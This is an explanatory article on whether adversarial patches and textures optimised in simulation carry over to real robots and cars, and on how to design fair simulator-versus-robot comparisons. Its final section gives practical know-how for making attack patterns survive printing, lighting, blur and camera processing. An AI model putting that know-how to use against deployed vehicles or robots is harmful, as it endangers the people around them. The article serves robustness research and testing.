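# Whether adversarial attacks found in simulation transfer to real robots and vehicles

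## What it means for an attack to carry over from simulation to a robot

Many robots and experimental self-driving cars use a neural network to turn each camera image into a steering angle or an arm movement. It is well documented that an optimisation program can find changes to the image that make the network's output badly wrong. Some of these changes are too faint to notice, while others are as obvious as a bright sticker. Researchers call them adversarial attacks, and for robots they usually look for them in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Whether the same attack then works on a physical machine has to be tested, and people often mean different things by "works".

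*Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, Conference on Robot Learning, 2023) describes a simple case. The researchers taped a square track on the floor and trained a network to drive a RACECAR/J, a small radio-controlled research car, around it. From 2,161 phone images, they built a three-dimensional model of the room that software could draw from any viewpoint. In that model, they placed a cube at one corner, where the car's camera would see it during the turn, and adjusted its colours until the simulated car ran wide. They then showed the real car the same colours on a 27-inch monitor at the same corner. On some runs the car understeered and left the track, which never happened with random colours.

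The network that drives the car is a *policy*, a learned controller that turns camera images or other sensor readings into actions. A *simulator* replaces everything around the policy. Its renderer draws what the camera would see from a given position, and its dynamics model computes where the car ends up after a given action. The coloured cube is an *observation attack*, which causes wrong actions by changing what the policy senses, without changing the policy itself. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from altered dynamics, where the same action has a different effect, as on a slippery floor, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. They point out that a changed observation affects the rest of a run only if it changes the policy's decision at that moment.

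Observation attacks include the *adversarial patch*, an optimised pattern on a flat surface, and the *adversarial texture*, an optimised pattern on a three-dimensional object. A third form, the *universal perturbation*, is a fixed image change that software adds to every camera frame. All of them act in a *closed loop*, where each action changes the next image. A small steering error at the start of a bend changes the camera's view, the policy reacts to that view, and the error either grows or dies out. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) therefore regard prediction errors on single images as a poor guide to what a moving vehicle will do.

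### How a search finds a pattern

Suppose the attacker can read the policy's internal weights. Calculus then gives a gradient: one number per pixel, which states how much the output would shift, and in which direction, if that pixel got slightly brighter. The simplest attack takes one step along it. With $o$ for the image, $\pi$ for the policy and $u^*$ for the correct action,

$$o' = o + \eta, \qquad \eta \propto \nabla_o\, \mathcal{L}(\pi(o), u^*),$$

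where $\mathcal{L}$ is a score that grows as the output departs from the correct one.

A moving car needs more than this, because one set of colours has to do its work through a whole turn. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a control problem:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \mathrm{CTE}(x_t) \quad \text{where} \quad o_t = h_\theta(x_t), \quad u_t = \pi(o_t), \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

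Here $\theta$ stands for the colours on the cube, $x_t$ for the car's position and heading at step $t$, $h$ for the renderer and $f$ for the model of the car. CTE is the *cross-track error*, the distance between the car and the line it should follow. The program simulates a drive, adds up the error, works backwards through the three equations to find how much each colour value contributed, adjusts all the colours slightly, and repeats. Fifty rounds were enough. The team left out of the backward calculation how the view changes because earlier steps of the attack have already turned the car. Including this effect made the objective too jagged to optimise.

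The backward pass runs through the renderer, but ordinary simulators such as CARLA, which is common in driving research, supply no gradients. The model of the room solves this because it is a *surrogate scene*, a model of the real place learned from photographs, in which an attack can follow gradients. Other groups keep the ordinary simulator and add a second renderer. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use the simulator to draw the scene and a differentiable renderer to draw only the attacked object, then paste the object over the scene. *Tex3D* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with the physics simulator MuJoCo, which passes the object's pose, the camera viewpoint and the lighting to the second renderer at every step.

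All of this assumes *white-box* access, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as full knowledge of the system. NIST says the main reason for white-box tests is to represent the worst possible adversary. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and read outputs; "gray-box" covers the range between. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made black-box attacks on two *vision-language-action models*, large models that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. They searched for a texture for a small sphere that would disrupt a robot arm's task when the sphere was in view. At each step they randomly shifted every pixel of the texture slightly up or down, ran the task, ran it again with all the shifts reversed, and updated the texture based on the difference in disruption. The search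 took about a week on one data-centre GPU. Lee and colleagues, who had gradients and attacked a far smaller policy, ran 10,000 steps in about five hours on a consumer GPU.

### Why researchers search in simulation

Few people search for attacks on hardware, because black-box search takes so many runs. Yang and colleagues needed at least a thousand for each pairing of model and task (500 steps at two runs per step), and many of those runs had to end in failure for the search to succeed. Testing is even harder with full-size vehicles. Stocco and colleagues call such tests costly, hazardous and out of reach for most academic groups, and *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (Li, Auerbach and Okhrin, 2024) adds that regulation often keeps experimental cars off public roads. Small cars are popular for these reasons. The survey lists a Donkey Car at about $350, an F1TENTH racer at $3,800 and the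 outdoor AutoRally at $10,000.

Repeatability matters as much as money. A simulator can replay a run from the same starting point and under the same light, but a physical robot's performance changes over time. Stocco and colleagues had to recharge their Donkey Car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 volts, because a weaker battery worsened both the predictions and the driving.

These conveniences help explain why much of the work is tested only in simulation. In the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the test platforms for attacks on robot control are mostly simulators and simulated benchmarks such as MuJoCo, Gym and LIBERO. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), includes a table that marks some attacks on vision-language-action models as simulation only and others as simulation plus a real robot.

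### Four settings for the same attack

The *rendering gap* is the difference between how a simulator draws a scene and how a real camera records it. The *dynamics gap* is the difference between how the simulated robot and the real one move and respond. Researchers test attacks in four settings that introduce these gaps gradually.

In simulation, the pattern, the camera and the robot are all software, so neither gap with the real world affects the attack. A pattern can still weaken when moved from one simulator to another. When Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues moved textures from a surrogate scene into CARLA, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

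In *digital injection*, software adds the attack to a real robot's camera images while the robot drives. Stocco and colleagues added a universal perturbation to each camera frame from a moving Donkey Car. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues placed a green target at the corner, tracked it and the car with a motion-capture system, and drew the cube's face into the video where the target stood. Injection exposes the attack to the whole dynamics gap, including motor lag, tyre grip and the delay between image and action. The rendering gap applies almost only to the background, because the pattern's pixels reach the policy nearly as the optimiser produced them. An attacker would need access to the robot's software to do this, so injection is better evidence of the policy's sensitivity than of the threat from an outsider who can only put up a poster.

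A pattern shown on a screen reaches the camera's sensor through air and a lens. The display's colours, its brightness at an angle, the camera's exposure and the sensor's noise all change how the pattern appears in the image, and these changes make up the rendering gap for the pattern itself. But a screen supplies its own light, and the RACECAR/J team chose one to keep the lighting simple.

A printed or painted attack can look different to a camera than it did in simulation, because ink covers a narrower range of colours than most displays, shadows fall across the surface, and paper bends and shines. Yang and colleagues penalise abrupt colour changes in their texture partly so that it will still work despite printing errors and changes in light. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports physical tests in two stages, first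 with photographs of printed images that contained the patch, then with printed patches placed in real scenes. The detectors were not controlling a vehicle, so the tests covered the rendering gap but not the dynamics gap.

An added gap between simulation and the real robot can weaken an attack or strengthen it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) gives reasons to expect weaker attacks on real robot arms: camera images have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, and trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy partly make up for bad decisions. On the RACECAR/J, the attack's effect was larger in one real test than in simulation and smaller in the other. The car's cross-track error, summed over a run, was 48 on a *clean run*, meaning a run of the same robot and task with no attack. The optimised texture raised the total to 157 in the surrogate scene. On the real car,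 the total was 248 under digital injection and 76 in front of the monitor, with wide variation in both cases across five versions of the attack.

### Three questions that share one word

*Pattern transfer*, the narrowest sense of "carrying over", means that a specific pattern made in simulation still works on the robot. Yang and colleagues tested this by taking their sphere to a real two-armed robot. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also tested it, by optimising patches on simulated tasks, printing them and showing them to a real robot. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked runs that end in the failure the study defines. This rate depends heavily on how large a change the attacker may make, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) stresses for image classifiers, so reports of the rate should always state that limit.

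*Verdict transfer* means that the same kind of attack has the same outcome, failure or no failure, in the simulator and on the robot. The pattern itself doesn't have to carry over. Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones, computed the perturbation separately for each network, and compared the outcomes. They call this "transferability of failures". Because each network had its own perturbation, their Donkey Car experiment provides no evidence about whether a pattern made in a simulator still works through a real camera. The term is therefore not interchangeable with the similar-sounding "sim-to-real transfer rate" that Yang and colleagues report.

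Two ratios describe how well verdicts match. *Simulator precision* is the share of simulated failures that recur on hardware, and *simulator recall* is the share of hardware failures that also occurred in simulation. For example, if 10 of 20 attack conditions cause failures in simulation, and six of those 10 plus two others cause failures on the robot, precision is six in ten, or 60%, and recall is six in eight, or 75%.

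A safety engineer probably cares most about the robot's *worst-case vulnerability*, which is how badly it fails under the best attack anyone could make on hardware, from whatever source. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define the general version as the average, over inputs, of the largest loss any permitted change can cause. Testers usually can't compute that maximum exactly, so they approximate it with the strongest attacks they have, and a failed attack does not show that no attack would succeed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes checking a failed attack by running it on a version of the defence that is vulnerable by design. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the original is little evidence that the original is robust.

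The RACECAR/J experiment shows that a policy can remain vulnerable even when a particular attack pattern transfers poorly. The texture mostly failed to transfer when it was shown on a monitor, but when the same policy received it with its pixels intact, the car strayed further than it had in simulation. The policy's designers suspect that the monitor altered the colours. An attacker who measured the display and corrected for it might recover much of the lost effect. This is a guess, since the experiment included no such attacker, but the weak monitor result cannot rule it out and so does not show that the car is fairly safe at that corner.

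"Simulation overstates the danger" therefore has a different meaning for each question.

| Question | Simulation overstates when | Simulation understates when |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern transfer | the same pattern causes more failures, or larger errors, in simulation than on the robot | the same pattern does more harm on the robot |
| Verdict transfer | simulated failures do not recur on hardware (low precision) | the robot fails where the simulator showed no failure (low recall) |
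| Worst-case vulnerability | the strongest attack in simulation does more harm than any attack could do on hardware | some attack on hardware does more harm than anything the simulated search found |

When a study compares pass/fail verdicts, a simulator can both predict failures that the robot does not have and miss failures that it does. If the simulator and the robot each fail in ten of 20 conditions but share none of them, the totals match even though the simulator is wrong about every condition. Stocco and colleagues conclude that simulation tends to overestimate adversarial failures, but they compare verdicts under digital injection, so the conclusion does not automatically extend to printed patches or to the worst case.

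One physical attack that is stronger than everything the simulated search found is enough to show that simulation understated the worst case. Showing that simulation overstated it is harder, because that would require an upper bound on the strength of every attack someone could build, which a series of failed adversarial posters does not provide.

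## How to set up a fair comparison between simulator and robot

A simulated attack and a physical one are comparable only if both robots do the same task and failure is defined the same way for both. Otherwise, a longer track or a lighter object on the table can produce a difference in results that looks like a transfer gap. Researchers should settle most of these details before the first hardware run, when nobody yet knows which result each choice would favour.

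### Match the camera, the speed and the task

The simulated camera needs the same resolution, field of view, mounting position and frame rate as the real one. The first three determine how many pixels a pattern covers. Speed and control rate should also match, because they determine how many decisions the pattern can affect. For example, if a pattern is in view over two metres of track and the policy acts 20 times a second, a car makes 40 decisions in that stretch at one metre per second but only 20 at two metres per second.

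Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, set a good example for comparisons with robot arms. They copied the calibration of both cameras into the simulator, aligned the robot's base by hand, kept the real control rate and gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and on the robot. Small differences in an object's position can change the outcome, so they simulated 20 starting points within a two-centimetre square around each real one and averaged the scores. They also tuned the simulated lights until the policy performed as well as possible, which would be risky in an attack study because it could make the simulated robot more robust than the real one. It is safer to tune until the failure rates without an attack match in simulation and on the robot, using runs set aside for that purpose.

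Even careful matching of a simulator to a real setup can miss differences between them. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies on the same 45 table layouts in a simulator and on the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, and placed the real objects by projecting the simulated outlines into the overhead camera's view. But the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and slid when the arm touched it. One policy put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated runs and three of nine real ones. The study involved no attack, but if the bin had carried an adversarial patch and there had been no runs without it, the patch would have seemed to cause the real failures.

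In vehicle tests, the simulated and real tracks often differ. If an attack gives a car a 10% chance of running off the track at each bend, the car fails in 34% of runs on a track with four bends and in 72% on a track with twelve, even though it is equally vulnerable on both. Testers who can't build equal tracks should compare failures per bend or per metre.

Replaying a real test in simulation with its recorded timing can separate set-up errors from faults in the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size self-driving car that turned right while a pedestrian dummy hesitated in the road. They took the dummy's actual timing from the track recordings, entered it into the simulator and ran each case five more times. The five repeats differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4 metres, but the simulated and real paths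 still differed by about a metre on average, so mistimed equipment did not explain the whole gap.

### Fix one definition of failure

Fremont and colleagues counted a test as a failure, both in simulation and in the real world, if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Software can check this from position logs without human judgement. The rule is crude, though, because it ignores the car's shape. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre and the side only 0.95 metres, so the same distance from the centre can mean a near-collision at the front but a tolerable gap at the side.

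Robot arm tasks often depend on a person to score them. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the empty cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and the third a success. The team recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance and that someone else do the scoring.

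The same written rule can produce different scores if simulated and real runs are measured differently. Hickok's simulator registers any contact above 0.05 newtons, but an operator watching a real arm can't see contact that light. Badithela and colleagues graded real runs on a five-step scale and simulated runs on a three-step one. An easy check is to have the human scorer grade some videos of simulated runs and count the disagreements with the software.

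### Measure clean runs in both worlds

The quantity to compare is the net effect of the attack, its failure rate minus the clean failure rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} = F_{\text{sim}}^{\text{attack}} - F_{\text{sim}}^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{real}} = F_{\text{real}}^{\text{attack}} - F_{\text{real}}^{\text{clean}},$$

where $F$ is the share of runs that fail. If $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$ is larger, the simulator overstates the effect of these attacks on this robot.

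Recent work on unattacked policies shows why the subtraction matters. Simulators often rank policies well but predict their success rates poorly. Hickok's simulator ranked all five policies correctly but overestimated their success by 9 to 31 percentage points. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports the correct order in eight of nine comparisons, with an average error of 31 points in the success rates. Simulators can also underestimate success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success for all but one combination of policy and task. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies that stacked dishes in 100%, 100% and 40% of real runs succeeded in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated runs, yet the correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.88. A high correlation therefore doesn't justify comparing raw attack success rates between simulator and robot.

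In Hickok's 225 pairs of runs, the simulated arm failed 99 times and the real arm 146 times, so the clean failure rates were 44% and 65%. If an attack raised both to 90%, the attack success rates would be equal, but the net effect would be 46 percentage points in simulation and 25 on the robot.

Part of that difference is a ceiling effect. The real arm failed in 65% of clean runs, so an attack could add at most 35 points to its failure rate, compared with 56 for the simulated arm. Dividing the net effect by the clean success rate corrects for this, because it gives the share of otherwise successful runs that the attack ruins. An attack that ruined every run would then score 100% both in simulation and on the real arm. The correction doesn't help when nearly all attacked runs fail in both settings, because a strong attack and a much stronger one then look the same. Testing several patch sizes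 or perturbation strengths, including some that cause failure only about half the time, solves this problem.

Clean runs have to come from the same session as the attacked ones. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that one shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but in 0 of 8 from the same starting conditions after someone reorganised the lab. A tester who had put up an adversarial patch after the reorganisation and relied on the old clean runs would have attributed the 65-percentage-point drop to the patch.

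The way a policy is chosen can also distort the clean failure rate. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes a common habit of trying several well-trained policies on the robot and keeping whichever works best. Some of the chosen policy's good runs will have been luck, so the tester should measure its clean failure rate again on new runs and exclude the runs used to select it.

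### Add a random pattern of the same size

A bright square beside the track is unfamiliar to the policy whatever its colours, so it may disrupt the policy even without optimisation. To measure the optimisation's contribution, testers need a third condition with an unoptimised pattern of the same size, in the same place and with similar colours. Shuffling the tiles of the adversarial patch is an easy way to make one. For a universal perturbation, the equivalent is random noise with the same maximum change per pixel. Several random patterns are better than one, since a single pattern may happen to be disruptive.

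If a robot fails in 10% of clean runs, 40% of runs with a random pattern and 70% of attacked runs, any unusual object of that size would account for half of the 60-point increase. The random pattern should be tested in the simulator too, because simulators are also inaccurate for ordinary visual changes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five policies. Under changes such as blur and altered lighting, the correlation between the policies' simulated and real rankings was 0.7 for one simulator, 0.6 for another and zero for the third. These figures are rough because each combination of policy, task and change had only five real runs.

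### Choose which attacks go to hardware

One way to save scarce hardware time is to search for attacks in simulation and test only the successful ones on the robot. Lee and colleagues did this with adversarial objects and a Fetch robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar case without patches, in which the Gemini Robotics team found unsafe behaviours in a learned video simulator and then reproduced them on the robot. Such tests can show whether simulated failures also happen on the robot, but not which failures the simulation missed.

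Simulator precision is $a/(a+b)$ and recall is $a/(a+c)$, where $a$ counts the conditions in which the attack succeeds both in simulation and on the robot, $b$ those in which it succeeds only in simulation, and $c$ those in which it succeeds only on the robot. If a study tests the robot only with attacks that worked in simulation, $c$ is zero by design and recall is 100% however bad the simulator is. Comparing success rates has the same problem. If every chosen pattern defeats the simulated robot in 100% of runs, the physical rate can only be equal or lower, so the study can't find that simulation understates the danger.

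Hickok's data include a robot run of every layout, whatever happened in simulation. Of the 99 failures in simulation, 89 also occurred on the robot, a precision of 90%. The robot failed 146 times in total, so recall was 61% (89 of 146). Testing only the 99 simulated failures on hardware would have given the same precision but missed the other 57 real failures.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when mainly the patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy, which found disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 had a biopsy, which found disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied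 patients with normal scans represent 400, and correcting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers the figure to 57%.

The same correction works for robots, provided that some simulated non-failures also go to hardware. Let $w$ be the share of all simulated cases that failed, $p_1$ the share of those that fail again when tested on the robot, and $p_0$ the share of simulated non-failures that fail on the robot. Then

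$$\text{recall} = \frac{w\,p_1}{w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_0}.$$

Fremont and colleagues ran both "safe" and "unsafe" simulated cases on the track, so precision and recall can be calculated from their data. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. On the track, five of eight runs of "unsafe" cases broke the distance rule, as did one of 15 runs of "safe" cases. Precision was therefore 63%. The raw counts give a recall of five in six, or 83%, but this is too high because "safe" cases made up 98% of the simulated total and only 65% of the track runs. Weighting the track results by the simulated proportions gives a recall of $0.02 \times 0.625$ divided by $0.02 \times 0.625 + 0.98 \times 0.067$, or about 16%.

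That 16% is probably too low. The formula assumes that cases are drawn at random within each group, as testers should do, but the team picked its cases by eye from a plot. Ten of the 15 "safe" runs came from cases chosen for being close to the unsafe region, and the only failure was among those ten. The figure also depends heavily on that one failure, without which it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this problem, and in their example, one missed case instead of two moves the corrected figure from 77% to 87%. If about one in 15 cases that are safe in simulation fails on the robot, a tester needs to run roughly 75 such cases to expect five failures.

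Practical limits also affect the choice. Fremont and colleagues left out one group of unsafe cases because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. For a similar reason, the legged-robot study *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) excludes physical disturbances from its comparison of simulator and robot. Such exclusions are reasonable, but the results then apply only to the attacks that were tested.

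Choosing the best of many simulated patterns creates a milder bias. The best pattern's score is usually partly due to luck, so it would drop somewhat on hardware even if the simulator were perfect. Rerunning the chosen pattern in simulation from new starting points gives a fairer baseline and takes little effort.

Random selection also allows testers to combine the two kinds of run. Badithela and colleagues simulate $N$ conditions, draw $n$ of them at random for the robot, and correct the simulated average by the mean difference in the pairs:

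$$\hat{F}_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j),$$

where $f$ is the simulated outcome and $y$ the real one. On their arm, the method saved 20 to 25% of hardware runs when simulated and real scores correlated moderately or well, and nothing when the correlation was near zero. It helps only if the differences $y-f$ vary less than the real outcomes do. Hickok's counts, pooled over the five policies, fail this condition narrowly (a variance of 0.25 against 0.23), even though that simulator ranked the policies perfectly.

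### Decide how many runs to make

Suppose that thousands of simulated runs have pinned the simulated failure rate at 80%, and that the true rate on the robot is 60%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none (a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the test's power). With $p_0 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.6$, the number of physical runs is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2} \approx 36.$$

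If the simulated rate is also an estimate from a limited number of runs, both sides contribute noise:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_0-p_1)^2} \approx 80 \text{ per side}.$$

Matching each physical run with a simulated run from the same start reduces the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if 30% of the pairs disagree. The survey assumes the 30% because the literature on hands does not report it. Hickok's data support that figure for comparisons between simulator and robot, with 67 of 225 pairs (30%) disagreeing.

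Comparing net effects costs more, because the clean rate on the robot is uncertain too.

| Comparison (a 20-point difference, 5% two-sided test, 80% power) | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Physical rate against a well-measured simulated rate | about 36 physical |
| Physical and simulated rates, both estimated | about 80 on each side |
| Matched pairs, 30% of which disagree | 57 pairs |
| Physical net effect against a well-measured simulated one, clean failure rate 10% in both worlds | about 54 attacked and 54 clean, all physical |

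Many robot experiments are much smaller. Of the 89 papers with real-robot tests in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 19 don't report the number of runs, and the rest most often report ten per condition.

Graded scores can make a small number of runs more informative. A car that drifts to the edge of its lane and recovers passes just like one that stays centered, but its cross-track error is larger. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents tests for graded scores that let a tester check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence suffices. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this kind of test reduces hardware runs by about 45%. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces false alarms far more often than 5% of the time.

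### Repeat runs, and count them honestly

One run per attack isn't enough to judge whether it transfers, because repeated runs of the same case can give different results. Fremont and colleagues ran the same "unsafe" case four times on the track, and the car broke the distance rule in two of them. In five runs of a "safe" case, the car's closest approach to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

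However, repeats of the same case are not independent evidence. The 23 track runs came from only seven cases, so the interval around any of those percentages is wider than 23 separate tests would give. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation can also make runs resemble one another. When a robot does many jobs without a reset, each job starts from the state the previous one left, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence between jobs.

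A standard formula shows the cost. If $n$ runs come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Ten runs of each of five patterns, with $\rho = 0.5$, are worth about nine. To support a claim about an attack method, it is therefore better to optimise more patterns from different random starts than to keep repeating a few.

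Clean, random and attacked runs should alternate within a session, so that a draining battery or the afternoon sun affects all three. Hickok alternated the four learned policies in blocks and checked the overhead view against a reference image before every run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also want the evaluator not to know which condition is running. This is easy to arrange when the attack is injected digitally. The operator can see a printed patch, but a second person can score a video in which the patch is masked.

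### Report counts and intervals

"80% of attacks succeeded" could mean 8 of 10 runs or 80 of 100. A reader who has the counts can compute an interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples because, unlike the usual approximation, it stays between 0 and 100% and does not shrink to nothing when every run has the same outcome. For a failure share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent runs, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

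$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If a robot fails in eight of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is 49% to 94%. If it fails in none of the ten, the interval is 0 to 28%, so a patch that never worked in ten attempts could still make the robot fail one time in four. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 runs per task for detailed comparisons, which reduces the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way when the failure rate is near 50%.

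Selective publication can make attacks appear to transfer better than they do, even when each paper reports its results well. Suppose an attack makes a real robot fail half the time, many groups test it with ten runs each, and only those that see seven or more failures publish. About 17% of the groups would publish, and their average failure rate would be 74%. If the simulated rate was around 75%, transfer would look nearly perfect in the published results, even though the true failure rate on the robot was a third lower than in simulation. To guard against this, a group can list the patterns and the planned number of runs before hardware tests begin, then report the counts for every listed pattern, including those that had no effect.

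## Preparing a simulated pattern for a real camera

A simulator can place an adversarial pattern in the camera image with exactly the colours the optimiser produced, but a physical pattern changes at every step between the printer or screen and the policy's input. The usual remedy is to imitate these steps during the search, so that the optimiser is more likely to find patterns that still work after them.

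### From pixel values to the policy's input

The pattern first loses colour when it is printed, because ink can reproduce fewer colours than a screen. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss for roof decals meant to hide vehicles from drone cameras. They printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Average chroma, or vividness, fell from 60.1 to 32.7.

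Room light also changes the colours. Under a yellowish bulb, the blue parts of a pattern darken, and a shadow across the panel adds an edge that wasn't in the optimised design. A glossy print can reflect a lamp as a white highlight that covers part of the pattern and moves as the robot moves. Matte paper prevents most of these highlights, and testers can keep the lighting constant or vary it at random during the search.

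Distance and viewing angle determine how much detail is left. If a camera's image is $W$ pixels wide and its horizontal field of view is $\Phi$, a flat panel of width $s$ at distance $d$, turned away by an angle $\varphi$, spans about

$$n \approx \frac{W}{2\tan(\Phi/2)}\cdot\frac{s\cos\varphi}{d}$$

pixels. The camera image on the RACECAR/J of Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues was 366 pixels wide. Assuming a 90-degree field of view, a 30 cm panel would have these widths in the image:

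| Distance | Facing the camera | Turned by 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 55 pixels | 27 pixels |
| 2 m | 27 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 4 m | 14 pixels | 7 pixels |

A light stripe and a dark stripe need at least one camera pixel each to stay distinct. At 2 m, each camera pixel covers 1.1 cm of the panel, so a pair of stripes less than about 2.2 cm wide merges into a single tone. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the limit for vertical stripes rises to 4.4 cm. A pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values to optimise, three for each pixel, but at 2 m the camera records the whole panel in about 750 pixels.

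The pattern therefore has to be coarse from the start. Shrestha and colleagues blurred their pattern to the camera's resolution before every evaluation. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues stored the colours of their simulated objects on coarse grids because finer grids caused aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a camera samples fine detail too sparsely.

The lens softens the image a little more and bends straight lines near the image's edges. A standard camera calibration measures this bending so that the renderer can copy it. Motion blur is harder to copy because it depends on how the robot moves. If the car in the example turns at 60 degrees per second and the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second, the panel smears across about two pixels. In dim light the camera may lengthen the exposure to a thirtieth of a second, which increases the smear to about six pixels, almost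 a quarter of the panel's width at 2 m. One remedy is to add random blur during the search. The simulated images of Shrestha and colleagues have no motion blur because their virtual camera stands still for every frame.

*ISPCloak* (2026) describes two kinds of noise that a camera's sensor adds: shot noise, which depends on the amount of light, and read noise, which doesn't. A built-in processor then corrects the black level and white balance, fills in the colour values that each sensor cell lacks, converts the colours and applies a brightness curve. Automatic exposure and white balance make an attacker's task harder because they respond to the whole scene. A large bright panel can make the camera darken the entire image, and a large orange one can shift every colour towards blue. The pattern can therefore change how it appears in the image, and a renderer with fixed camera settings can't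 reproduce this effect. Testers can lock both settings, but the result then applies only to robots that also run with them locked.

If the robot sends its video to another computer, compression removes more detail, and common formats remove fine colour detail first. Finally, software crops or shrinks the frame to the policy's input size. Halving the 366-pixel image would leave the panel with 14 pixels at 2 m. This resizing or cropping is the easiest step to imitate, because the tester can run the robot's own code inside the simulator.

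### Expectation over transformation

A pattern optimised on one image tends to depend on the details of that image. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues formalised in 2018, optimises the pattern's average effect over many random viewing conditions instead:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(I_\tau(\delta)),\,u^*_\tau\big)\Big].$$

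Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $\tau$ is one set of conditions (such as distance, angle, brightness and noise), and $\mathcal{T}$ is the range from which the program draws $\tau$. $I_\tau(\delta)$ is the camera image with the pattern in it under those conditions. The policy $\pi$, the correct action $u^*_\tau$ and the score $\mathcal{L}$ are defined as before.

The program can't average over every possible condition, so it estimates the average from small random samples:

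1. Draw a few sets of conditions, for example 1.4 m away, 20 degrees to the left, in dim light.
2. Render one camera image with the pattern for each set, and run the policy on each image.
3. Work backwards through the policy and the renderer to get a gradient for each image, then average the gradients.
4. Change the pattern's colours slightly in the direction of the average, and clip any value that leaves the allowed range.
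5. Repeat with new conditions, often thousands of times.

Every operation between the pattern and the policy's output needs a gradient. If an operation has none, as with a camera's built-in processor, researchers can train a neural network to imitate it and use the network's gradient instead.

The choice of $\mathcal{T}$ matters more than the formula. Lee and colleagues vary the distance and two angles between the robot's gripper and the adversarial object. They take these values from short simulated runs in which the current texture already affects the robot. The sample therefore includes the unusual viewpoints an attacked arm reaches, many of which would not appear in recordings of clean runs.

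For their tests on a real arm, Lee and colleagues also randomised the simulated lighting. This works only if the simulated range includes the light in the real room. For example, multiplying the whole image by a random brightness factor simulates changes in overall brightness, but not a coloured lamp or the edge of a shadow.

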